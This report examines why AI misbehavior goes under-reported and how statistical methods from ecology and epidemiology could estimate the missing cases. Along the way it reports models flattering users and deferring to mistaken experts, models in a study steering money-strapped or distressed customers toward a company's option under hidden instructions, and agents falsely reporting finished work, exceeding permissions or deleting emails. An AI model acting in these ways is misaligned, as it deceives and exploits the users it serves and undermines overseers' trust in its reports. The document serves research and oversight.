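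Tact isn't always misbehavior, since someone in distress may need comfort before criticism. The team tried to separate tone from judgment by counting only cases in which the model no longer implied that the user had acted wrongly. Users can't see what the model would have told a stranger, so they have little reason to suspect it held anything back. Developers could miss it too. *SyPS* (2026) warns that a model can look only moderately sycophantic on average while its judgment still shifts when a user seeks reassurance.

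Apparent expertise can have a similar effect. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that, on medical questions, DeepSeek V3.1's sycophancy score rose from 0.04 to 0.27 and Kimi K2's from 0.03 to 0.15 when an incorrect suggestion seemed to come from an expert. A doctor who is confidently mistaken would know how to report a bad answer, but may not notice one that agrees with her.

### A sales pitch built on the customer's troubles

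Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test of manipulation in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. They wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each and recorded which option each of 15 models preferred. They then gave the model instructions, hidden from the customer, to steer the customer toward the other option. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts without the hidden instructions, but with them it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight budget as the reason.

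To find out whether models single out vulnerable people, Jiang and colleagues compared pairs of customers who differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." They counted how often the model used that sentence to push the company's option. If the hidden instruction raised that rate from 2% to 20% of replies for poor customers and from 2% to 10% for comfortable ones, the targeting effect would be 18 minus 8, or 10 percentage points.

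Fourteen of the 15 models followed the hidden instruction, and 12 targeted customers who were distressed or short of money. In the nine openly available models, money troubles raised targeting by 10.4 points and distress by 6.7 points. But customers who said they didn't understand the subject were targeted slightly less than those who said they did, and having nobody to talk to made no difference.

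Among the newest models, the latest Gemini model had effects of about 20 points for both money and distress. GPT-5.4-mini followed the instruction in 31% of replies but exploited poor customers less than comfortable ones, and GPT-6.1-sol almost never followed it. These differences suggest that developers can prevent the behavior.

When a company secretly instructs its assistant to push customers toward something, the assistant does what the company wants, so the company has no reason to report it. Customers would struggle to prove that the instruction exists. Two people examined 50 pushy replies, some written under instructions to hide the goal, and tried to identify which came from a secret instruction. They were right 56% and 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. In an earlier experiment that Jiang and colleagues cite, the odds that people chose the worse option were five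 to eight times as high when a chatbot had a hidden objective, yet people still rated the chatbot as helpful.

All the customers in the 15-model test were fictional, and each sent one message in English. The models' hidden instructions always contradicted their own advice, which makes a conflict with the customer's interests more likely than in ordinary sales. The study doesn't show how many companies give instructions like these, which mostly determines how much manipulation happens in real use.

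### Other languages and slow harms

In multilingual tests, models have shown weaker refusals in low-resource languages, but they don't always make more factual errors outside English. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) compared four models on 433 engineering questions in Persian and English. Depending on the model, accuracy in English ranged from 0.2 points lower to 2.5 points higher than in Persian, and the overall difference wasn't statistically significant. Individual answers often changed with the language, but the changes mostly canceled out. This result is weak evidence about open-ended advice, because exam questions have one correct answer, and about languages with much less text than Persian.

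Some of those languages are left out of research because models write them poorly, which may also mean their speakers get poor answers. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested whether people understood a model's reply to a false statement. Most forms of pushback did not reliably convey that the statement was wrong, particularly when the model was indirect or mixed correction with agreement. The researchers excluded Hindi and Yoruba from this test because the models didn't consistently write natural-sounding answers in them.

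Slow harms are missing partly because of how databases define an incident. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues note that the AIID and AIAAIC treat an incident as a single event, so neither is likely to include harms that build up over time, such as isolation, addiction or the loss of critical thinking. They suspect that these harms fall mostly on the people who use AI. Experiments can capture only the beginning of such harms. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that manipulative answers still affected people's behavior a week later, and that people recovered less after repeated exposure. But someone might come to rely on a chatbot over years, and the effect could fade or grow in that time.

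### Why the gaps may hide less than this

The record may exaggerate the problems of coding agents because coders are well placed to report them, but this bias depends on the collection of incidents. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues found only three incidents involving AI-written code among 499 generative AI incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC. Malicious use, such as deepfake scams, contributed to 198. An analyst who relied on these databases would see very few coding failures, unlike one who relied on X posts.

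Companies may also catch failures before they do damage. Many business processes had checks long before AI, such as a second signature on a large payment. If an agent makes 100 false reports and reviewers catch 90, the company has a manageable problem and no reason to publicize it. The gap would then hide misbehavior that did little harm.

How well this works depends on what the reviewers see. Reviewers who compare the agent's report with bank records will catch a missing payment, but those who approve the agent's own summary will catch very little. Companies also can't test agents they don't know they have. METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught its cases, which is encouraging, but that conclusion concerns AI developers, which have more expertise than a typical insurer.

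A lack of reports can also mean that little happened, especially if the harm would be common and obvious. Suppose each victim of some failure had a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the public record. With 100,000 victims, we would expect ten reports, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 22,000. With 1,000 victims, the chance of seeing none would be 90%. So a lack of reports is decent evidence against a widespread, visible disaster, but not against a moderate number of cases. It is even weaker evidence against flattery or hidden sales goals, where the chance of a report may be far below 1 in 10,000.

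The experiments could also overstate the problem, since researchers design them to find failures. For each of the six suspicions, the table gives a finding that would count against it. For delusions, the Claude.ai study already shows that the public record misses harmful conversations, so the open question is whether those conversations lead to much harm.

| Kind of misbehavior | Finding that would show the gap hides nothing | Closest evidence so far |
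|---|---|---|
| False reports of completed work | At a random sample of companies, logs confirm what agents said they had done | None from ordinary business processes |
| Agents exceeding their permissions | Staff review a random sample of agents' actions and find none that they hadn't authorized | OpenAI's automated review found every case its employees had raised, but covers only its own coding agents |
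| Weaker refusals and more false statements in other languages | Fluent speakers grade current models on the same questions and find equal rates, including in low-resource languages | Similar exam results in Persian and English |
| Flattery and support for delusions | Clinicians ask all patients about chatbots, follow them, and find that users do no worse than similar nonusers | Danish psychiatric records, which suggest some harm but have no comparison group |
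| Worse or manipulative treatment | Real assistants give matched customers equally good advice whatever they reveal about themselves | GPT-6.1-sol's refusal to push hidden goals in tests |
| Slow harms | A randomized trial lasting a year or more finds no difference between people who use chatbots heavily and people who don't | None over a comparable period |

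## Can the missing reports be estimated?

Researchers can estimate some of the missing cases, but only with information that the reports don't contain. Ecologists, epidemiologists and city agencies have a similar problem when they count animals they never caught, infections no doctor recorded or fallen trees nobody called about. Some of their methods estimate a total from existing reports. Others, such as sampling conversations or surveying the public, don't depend on anyone reporting, so they suit the groups that the public record misses.

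### Two overlapping lists

Capture-recapture comes from ecology. A researcher catches some animals, tags and releases them, and later catches another batch. If few animals in the later batch have tags, most of the population is still untagged. Two lists of cases can replace the two catches:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of cases on the two lists, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total.

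In an invented example, one database has 300 incidents, another has 200, and 60 appear in both. The smaller database contains 20% of the larger one's incidents. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, the total is 1,000. The two databases hold 440 different incidents, so 560 are missing from both. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines*, which compared official and church records of deaths, calculates the missing number directly. It multiplies the cases found only on one list by those found only on the other, then divides by the cases on both. In the example above, that is 240 × 140 / 60 = 560.

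The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a case's presence on one doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. AIM and the AIID probably break this assumption, since Mengesha and colleagues think the two lists draw on substantially overlapping sources. A story in a major newspaper can easily reach both, while a case that no newspaper covered is unlikely to reach either. This makes the overlap larger than it would be if the lists were independent, so the estimate is too low. The table shows how this and two other problems would change the invented example.

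| Situation | On both lists | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent | 60 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both databases rely on the same newspapers | 120 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Researchers recognize only 40 of the 60 shared incidents | 40 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Another 5,000 cases had no chance of entering either list | 60 | 1,000 | 6,000 |

Researchers could miss matches between AI incident databases, because two databases may describe the same event under different titles and dates. They would also have to apply one definition of an incident to both lists. If only one list included deepfake scams, the scams would make that list longer without adding to the overlap, which would inflate the estimate.

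Statisticians can reduce dependence between sources by merging related ones. The Bohol team found that two of its official sources were closely connected, so it merged them into one list before comparing it with the church records. Researchers could merge AIM and the AIID into one list of news-based cases and compare it with posts on X. The merged list would still not be fully independent of X, because journalists find stories there too.

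Adding more sources helps to detect whether they depend on each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three, because checking for dependence between some sources always takes an additional one. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which discusses work-related deaths in Norway, points out that the assumption of independence can't be tested directly with only two lists. If the police and the labor inspectorate know that someone died at work, the doctor who examines the body probably knows it too, and records the death accordingly.

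Simulations of disease surveillance give some idea of how far off the estimates could be. In *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology with Applications to Pertussis and Pneumococcal Invasive Disease*, Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues (2016) simulated 500 sets of 5,000 disease cases and three surveillance systems that each detected some of them. In some scenarios, older patients were more likely to be detected, detection depended on where patients lived, or one system passed cases on to another. Each of the five methods they tested was biased in at least one scenario. In the most complicated scenario, methods that allowed earlier detections to influence later ones came within 20% to 30% of the true total.

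An error of that size would be acceptable for AI misbehavior, where the uncertainty is often a factor of ten or more. But Braeye and colleagues knew what to correct for because they had designed the connections between their systems. Nobody has mapped in comparable detail how AI stories spread between social media, newspapers and databases. Some links can be traced, as when AIM created one entry from press coverage of the almost 700 cases found on X.

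Cases that can't enter any list are a worse problem. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) shows that populations with very different numbers of hidden members can fit the same observed data equally well, because the lists contain almost no information about members whose chance of appearing is close to zero. More data of the same kind doesn't fix this, and a model that fits the listed cases perfectly can still be badly wrong about the unlisted ones.

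Johndrow and colleagues suggest estimating only the "observable" population, meaning the cases whose chance of appearing on at least one list exceeds some threshold. The error depends heavily on that threshold. Suppose 1,000 cases qualify and, optimistically, researchers know each listed case's chance of being listed. The typical error of the simplest estimate is then at most about 95 cases with a 10% threshold, but could be as large as 1,000 with a 0.1% threshold.

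An accurately stated capture-recapture result for AI would therefore be something like "about 1,000 cases that had a reasonable chance of reaching the news or X". It would leave out cases like those of the claims handler whose employer owns the log and the man who believes what his chatbot says about his neighbors.

The method also needs detailed records. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies it to deaths at sea, using a record of which reporting systems picked up each incident. It divides incidents into groups and estimates how many in each group went unrecorded. This works because the same systems were active throughout the period. A similar study of AI incidents would have to check whether its sources had changed. The OECD, for example, has changed AIM's method since 2024.

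### Giving some reports more weight

If researchers knew how likely each group was to report its cases, they could correct for missing reports by weighting the ones they have. Each report from a group that reports 5% of its cases would count as 20 cases. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) gives the general principle that the lower the chance of observing a case, the more the observed number must be scaled up. The main task in estimating the total is estimating that chance.

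Groups A and B, the invented groups that illustrated the reporting formula, show that an estimate can be far off when reporting is very rare. Group A's five expected reports, counted as 20 cases each, correctly give its 100 cases. Group B had 2,000 cases and reported 1 in 10,000, so each report would count as 10,000 cases. Usually nobody in Group B would report anything, and the estimate would be zero. Otherwise it would be at least 10,000. The estimates would average the correct 2,000 only over many repetitions.

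Reweighting fails for any group that reports nothing, because zero times any weight is still zero. If researchers give such a group the same weight as similar groups, they are assuming the number of missing reports rather than estimating it.

Mengesha and colleagues do a calculation of this kind for investment scams, which are crimes committed with AI rather than misbehavior by it, but the arithmetic is the same. The FBI received about 62,000 complaints in 2025 about a type of cryptocurrency fraud it associates with AI-generated media. In the FTC's consumer fraud surveys, around 4.8% of victims complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a private organization that handles complaints about companies. Multiplying the complaints by about 20 to account for victims who didn't complain gives an estimate of 1.24 million victims.

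That total is uncertain for two reasons. First, the surveys are old and cover all kinds of consumer fraud. The FBI's complainants reported losing $7.28 billion, or about $117,000 each, and people who lose that much are probably more likely to go to the authorities. If 20% of victims reported, the total would be 310,000. Second, no one knows how many of the scams involved AI. Only about 4,400 of all the investment fraud complaints that year mentioned AI, which would mean about 90,000 victims at the original weight.

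There isn't even an outdated equivalent of the 4.8% for chatbot misbehavior. Weights from surveys of who uses X would correct for membership of X but not for the decision to post, which may differ much more between groups. For example, 23% of American men and 14% of women use X, so each woman's post would count as 1.6 men's posts.

### Repeated reports of one event

Researchers can sometimes estimate reporting rates from the reports themselves. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied calls and messages to New York City about street trees, such as trees that had fallen or become dangerous. A neighborhood with few reports could have few tree problems or few people who report them. Liu and colleagues noticed that duplicate reports can help distinguish the two, which the number of incidents alone can't do.

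The first report of a fallen tree shows that the tree has fallen, and later reports of the same tree show how quickly people in the area report things. Researchers count the later reports made before the city inspects each tree, add up the counts for many trees, and divide by the total time between first report and inspection. For example, if three trees were inspected 10, 20 and 30 days after their first reports, and people sent six more reports in those 60 days, the reporting rate is 0.1 per tree per day. If reports arrive independently and at a steady rate, the average delay before someone reports a new problem is ten days.

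The count has to exclude the first report because the city's records include only trees that were reported at least once. Counting that report would make every neighborhood look more responsive than it is.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to data covering 2017 to 2020. For a hazardous tree in poor condition, the estimated average delay was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a less urgent problem with roots or sidewalks, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. Neighborhoods with higher incomes and more college graduates tended to report faster. In a comparison of smaller areas, people in downtown Manhattan reported at about three times the rate of people in Queens. Results from more than 900,000 reports in Chicago were largely similar, although some links with demographics differed.

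These delays imply that if a root problem lasts 100 days before it resolves itself, the chance that somebody reports it in time is about 59% in Manhattan and 36% in Queens. Liu and colleagues also tested their estimates using storms, because they knew roughly when those trees had fallen. They found that neighborhoods with more recorded incidents per tree reported no faster and, if anything, slightly more slowly, so the raw counts would have been a misleading measure of how willing people are to report.

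Most AI misbehavior doesn't meet the conditions for this method. Liu and colleagues say it suits public problems that several people come across separately, and does not easily handle private ones, such as bed bugs in an apartment. A conversation with a chatbot has one witness, so if that user doesn't report the misbehavior, nobody else will.

The duplicate reports in AI databases are poorly suited to estimating how many reports are missing. The reports on one AIID incident are often follow-up articles or the work of a single submitter. The 112 posts on X about the agent that deleted a user's emails mostly show how far the story spread. Liu and colleagues obtained anonymous caller details from the city to remove repeat reports from the same person. An equivalent study of X would have to remove repeats and also posts by people who had only read about the case.

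The method might work for faults rather than individual cases. Liu and colleagues mention bug reports as a possible application. When a new version of a coding agent starts deleting files, many developers may separately run into the problem and report it on GitHub, where programmers share code and track bugs. The first report would show that the fault exists, and later ones would show how readily users of that product report faults. Developers often close duplicate reports and link them to the original, which would make them easier to count, but users who find an existing report may decide not to write their own.

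Even then, the rate would depend on both how many users encountered the fault and how often they reported it. Ten reports a day could come from a thousand users who seldom reported it or from twenty who often did. To separate the two, researchers would need to know how many people encountered the fault, and usually only the developer could find that out.

### Random samples of conversations

Developers can avoid the reporting problem by examining a random sample of conversations, including those that nobody complained about. The best public example is Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude.ai, in which models screened and rated the conversations and software summarized them in groups to protect privacy.

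If about 1,140 of 1.5 million conversations have a severe problem, random variation adds an error of only about 6% in either direction. Mistakes by the model that flags conversations matter far more, and they are hard to measure when problems are rare. Suppose the model flags 1,000 conversations out of a million and people confirm 800. They then check 2,000 of the unflagged conversations and find one that the model missed. This suggests the model missed about 500 in the whole sample, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about a dozen to 2,800. To narrow this range, people would have to read many thousands of ordinary private conversations, which the privacy protections are meant to avoid.

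The sample also covers one week in December 2025, and about 60% of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5. A rate for that week is weak evidence about newer models. Privacy rules limited the researchers to one transcript at a time, so they couldn't follow someone whose dependence on Claude grew over months. Rates from other developers wouldn't be comparable unless all the developers agreed on definitions.

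The gaps in a sample depend on the product and on what data the developer is allowed to keep. The Claude.ai study covered consumer conversations, so it left out business customers and apps that other companies build on Claude, some of which also have consumers as users. For example, a teenager might talk to a companion chatbot that runs on a large developer's model, and the company behind the app would have the conversation.

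Developers can't sample business conversations covered by zero data retention, and the newer safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic still leave the full record with the customer. Even where a developer keeps API logs, its contracts may limit what it can do with them. Developers get no logs when people download a model and run it on their own computers.

The customers could do the sampling themselves. A bank with 200,000 agent tasks a year could check 500 of them against the underlying records. If it found no false reports, it could be fairly confident that they occurred in fewer than about 0.6% of tasks. An industry group could collect such figures from many companies without naming them. Companies that agree to take part are probably better organized than those that refuse, so the combined rate would likely be too low.

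Outsiders also need to check a developer's figures, because the developer chooses the definitions and decides whether to publish. The Claude.ai study is valuable partly because its findings aren't favorable to the company. Readers can't tell whether other developers have done similar studies and kept them private.

### Surveys and insurance claims

National surveys can reach people who never post, and they cover every chatbot rather than one company's. Mengesha and colleagues recommend them for harms that are too widespread, private or personal for individual incident reports. But the national surveys in their case study on chatbots and self-harm measure how much people use AI. In one from December 2025, 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice the share in 2024. In another from October 2025, 35% of adults under 50 used AI tools at least once a week for mental health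 support. These figures help estimate exposure, but a survey of harm would also have to ask what went wrong.

Such a survey is difficult when the harm is rare. Suppose that chatbots seriously harmed 1 in 1,000 American adults in a year, or about 260,000 people. A survey of 10,000 adults would include about ten of them. If 0.5% of the others wrongly said yes, because they misread the question or were thinking of an annoying answer, they would add about 50 false reports. The survey would then suggest that about 1.6 million people had been harmed, six times the true number.

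Good design can reduce this error. Interviewers can ask for the date, the product and what happened, and discard answers that don't fit the definition. They can also question more people in groups where harm is likely, such as psychiatric patients, and adjust for this afterward. Asking about common, concrete problems, such as an agent that deleted files, would produce more cases than asking about serious injury.

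A survey could also measure reporting probability directly by asking people who had noticed a problem whether they told anyone, and whom. Its precision would depend on how many affected people it found. If it found 300 and none had told a journalist, posted publicly or contacted an incident database, the reporting probability would probably be below 1%. Finding 300 would take about 6,000 respondents if the problem affected one adult in 20, but about 300,000 if it affected one in 1,000. The result would apply only to misbehavior that people noticed.

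Insurance could play a similar role for companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers build a shared incident database combining public cases with private ones from their policyholders. It also proposes mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous reporting system at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, modeled on NASA's system for aviation.

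An insurer knows how many companies it covers, including those that made no claim. If it also worked with model developers to track its customers' AI use, as the paper suggests for pricing, it could calculate incidents per unit of use. But companies tend not to claim for small losses, and most policies that currently cover AI agents do so without mentioning them. If an agent deleted a database, the claim might therefore be recorded as an ordinary software failure.

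### Comparing trends instead of totals

Mengesha and colleagues take a more modest approach. They ask whether harm is growing faster or slower than use, without estimating how much misbehavior there is. They hope that a bias that stays constant will cancel out.

An analyst first defines the question by specifying the people or systems at risk, the situation that exposes them, the harm to count and the period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods. The best evidence is direct measurement, such as the mandatory crash reports for self-driving cars. Estimates that combine several indirect sources are second best, and expert judgment is third. If experts can't agree, or their plausible range covers more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

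The results go into four categories.

| | Harm per use is rising | Harm per use is falling |
|---|---|---|
| Use is rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Use is falling | Concentrating | Receding |

The analyst also gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the true value very probably lies between half and twice the estimate. A computer then draws many possible values for harm and exposure and calculates how often each category comes up, allowing for cases where the direction is unclear. For self-driving cars, the result was 91% Mitigating, which fits the falling crash rate. For chatbots and self-harm, it was 59% Mitigating, 32% Unclassifiable and 10% Escalating.

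The self-harm result is weaker than it looks. The harm and exposure estimates both use the same number of relevant conversations, which cancels out when one is divided by the other. That leaves only the share of bad answers, which fell from 60% in 2024 to about a third in 2025. The "mitigating" result therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's models improving in OpenAI's own tests, and on the assumption that other companies' chatbots improved just as much. That assumption became more important over the same two years, as ChatGPT's share of chatbot users fell from about 80% to 60%.

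One of the method's strengths is that it lets researchers decline to classify a trend when the data are inadequate. The team examined whether AI-enabled data breaches at large financial companies were becoming more common. In Verizon's annual report on data breaches, breaches at these companies fell from 117 to 50 between two years, while breaches in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The team thought the fall was probably noise, because the organizations that give Verizon their data change from year to year. The number of attempted attacks was also unknown, so the team declined to classify the trend. It also declined to classify the trend in wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition, because too little data exists on how often local police use the technology.

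The Verizon figures also show when the bias does not cancel out. It cancels only if the reporting probability for the whole population is stable, and that probability can change even if every individual is as willing to report as before. In the invented example below, technical users always report 10% of their cases and other users always report 1%.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 20 million |
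| Cases among technical users | 1,000 | 500 |
| Cases among other users | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Reports from technical users | 100 | 50 |
| Reports from other users | 10 | 40 |
| Total cases per million conversations | 200 | 225 |
| Total reports per million conversations | 11 | 4.5 |

Misbehavior became 12.5% more common per conversation, while reports per conversation fell by 59%. An analyst who relied on the reports would choose Mitigating, but the right answer is Escalating. This scenario is plausible because chatbots have been spreading fast among older and less technical people. If agents instead become popular with programmers who document everything, reports could rise much faster than cases.

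The same problem can affect data inside a company. Sharma and colleagues caution that the rise in potential for distortion in user-rated Claude conversations may partly reflect a change in who gives feedback. Two random samples of conversations, taken a year apart and assessed the same way, would not depend on who chose to give feedback.

Analysts who have only reports can protect themselves by calculating a separate trend for each group. In the example, reports from technical users halved and reports from other users quadrupled, exactly as their cases did. Calculating separate trends requires knowing who sent each report, or at least the language, country and type of product involved, but the databases often lack these details. The smaller groups would also produce few reports, and Mengesha and colleagues' software does not calculate a trend from a database with fewer than three matching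 incidents in either period.
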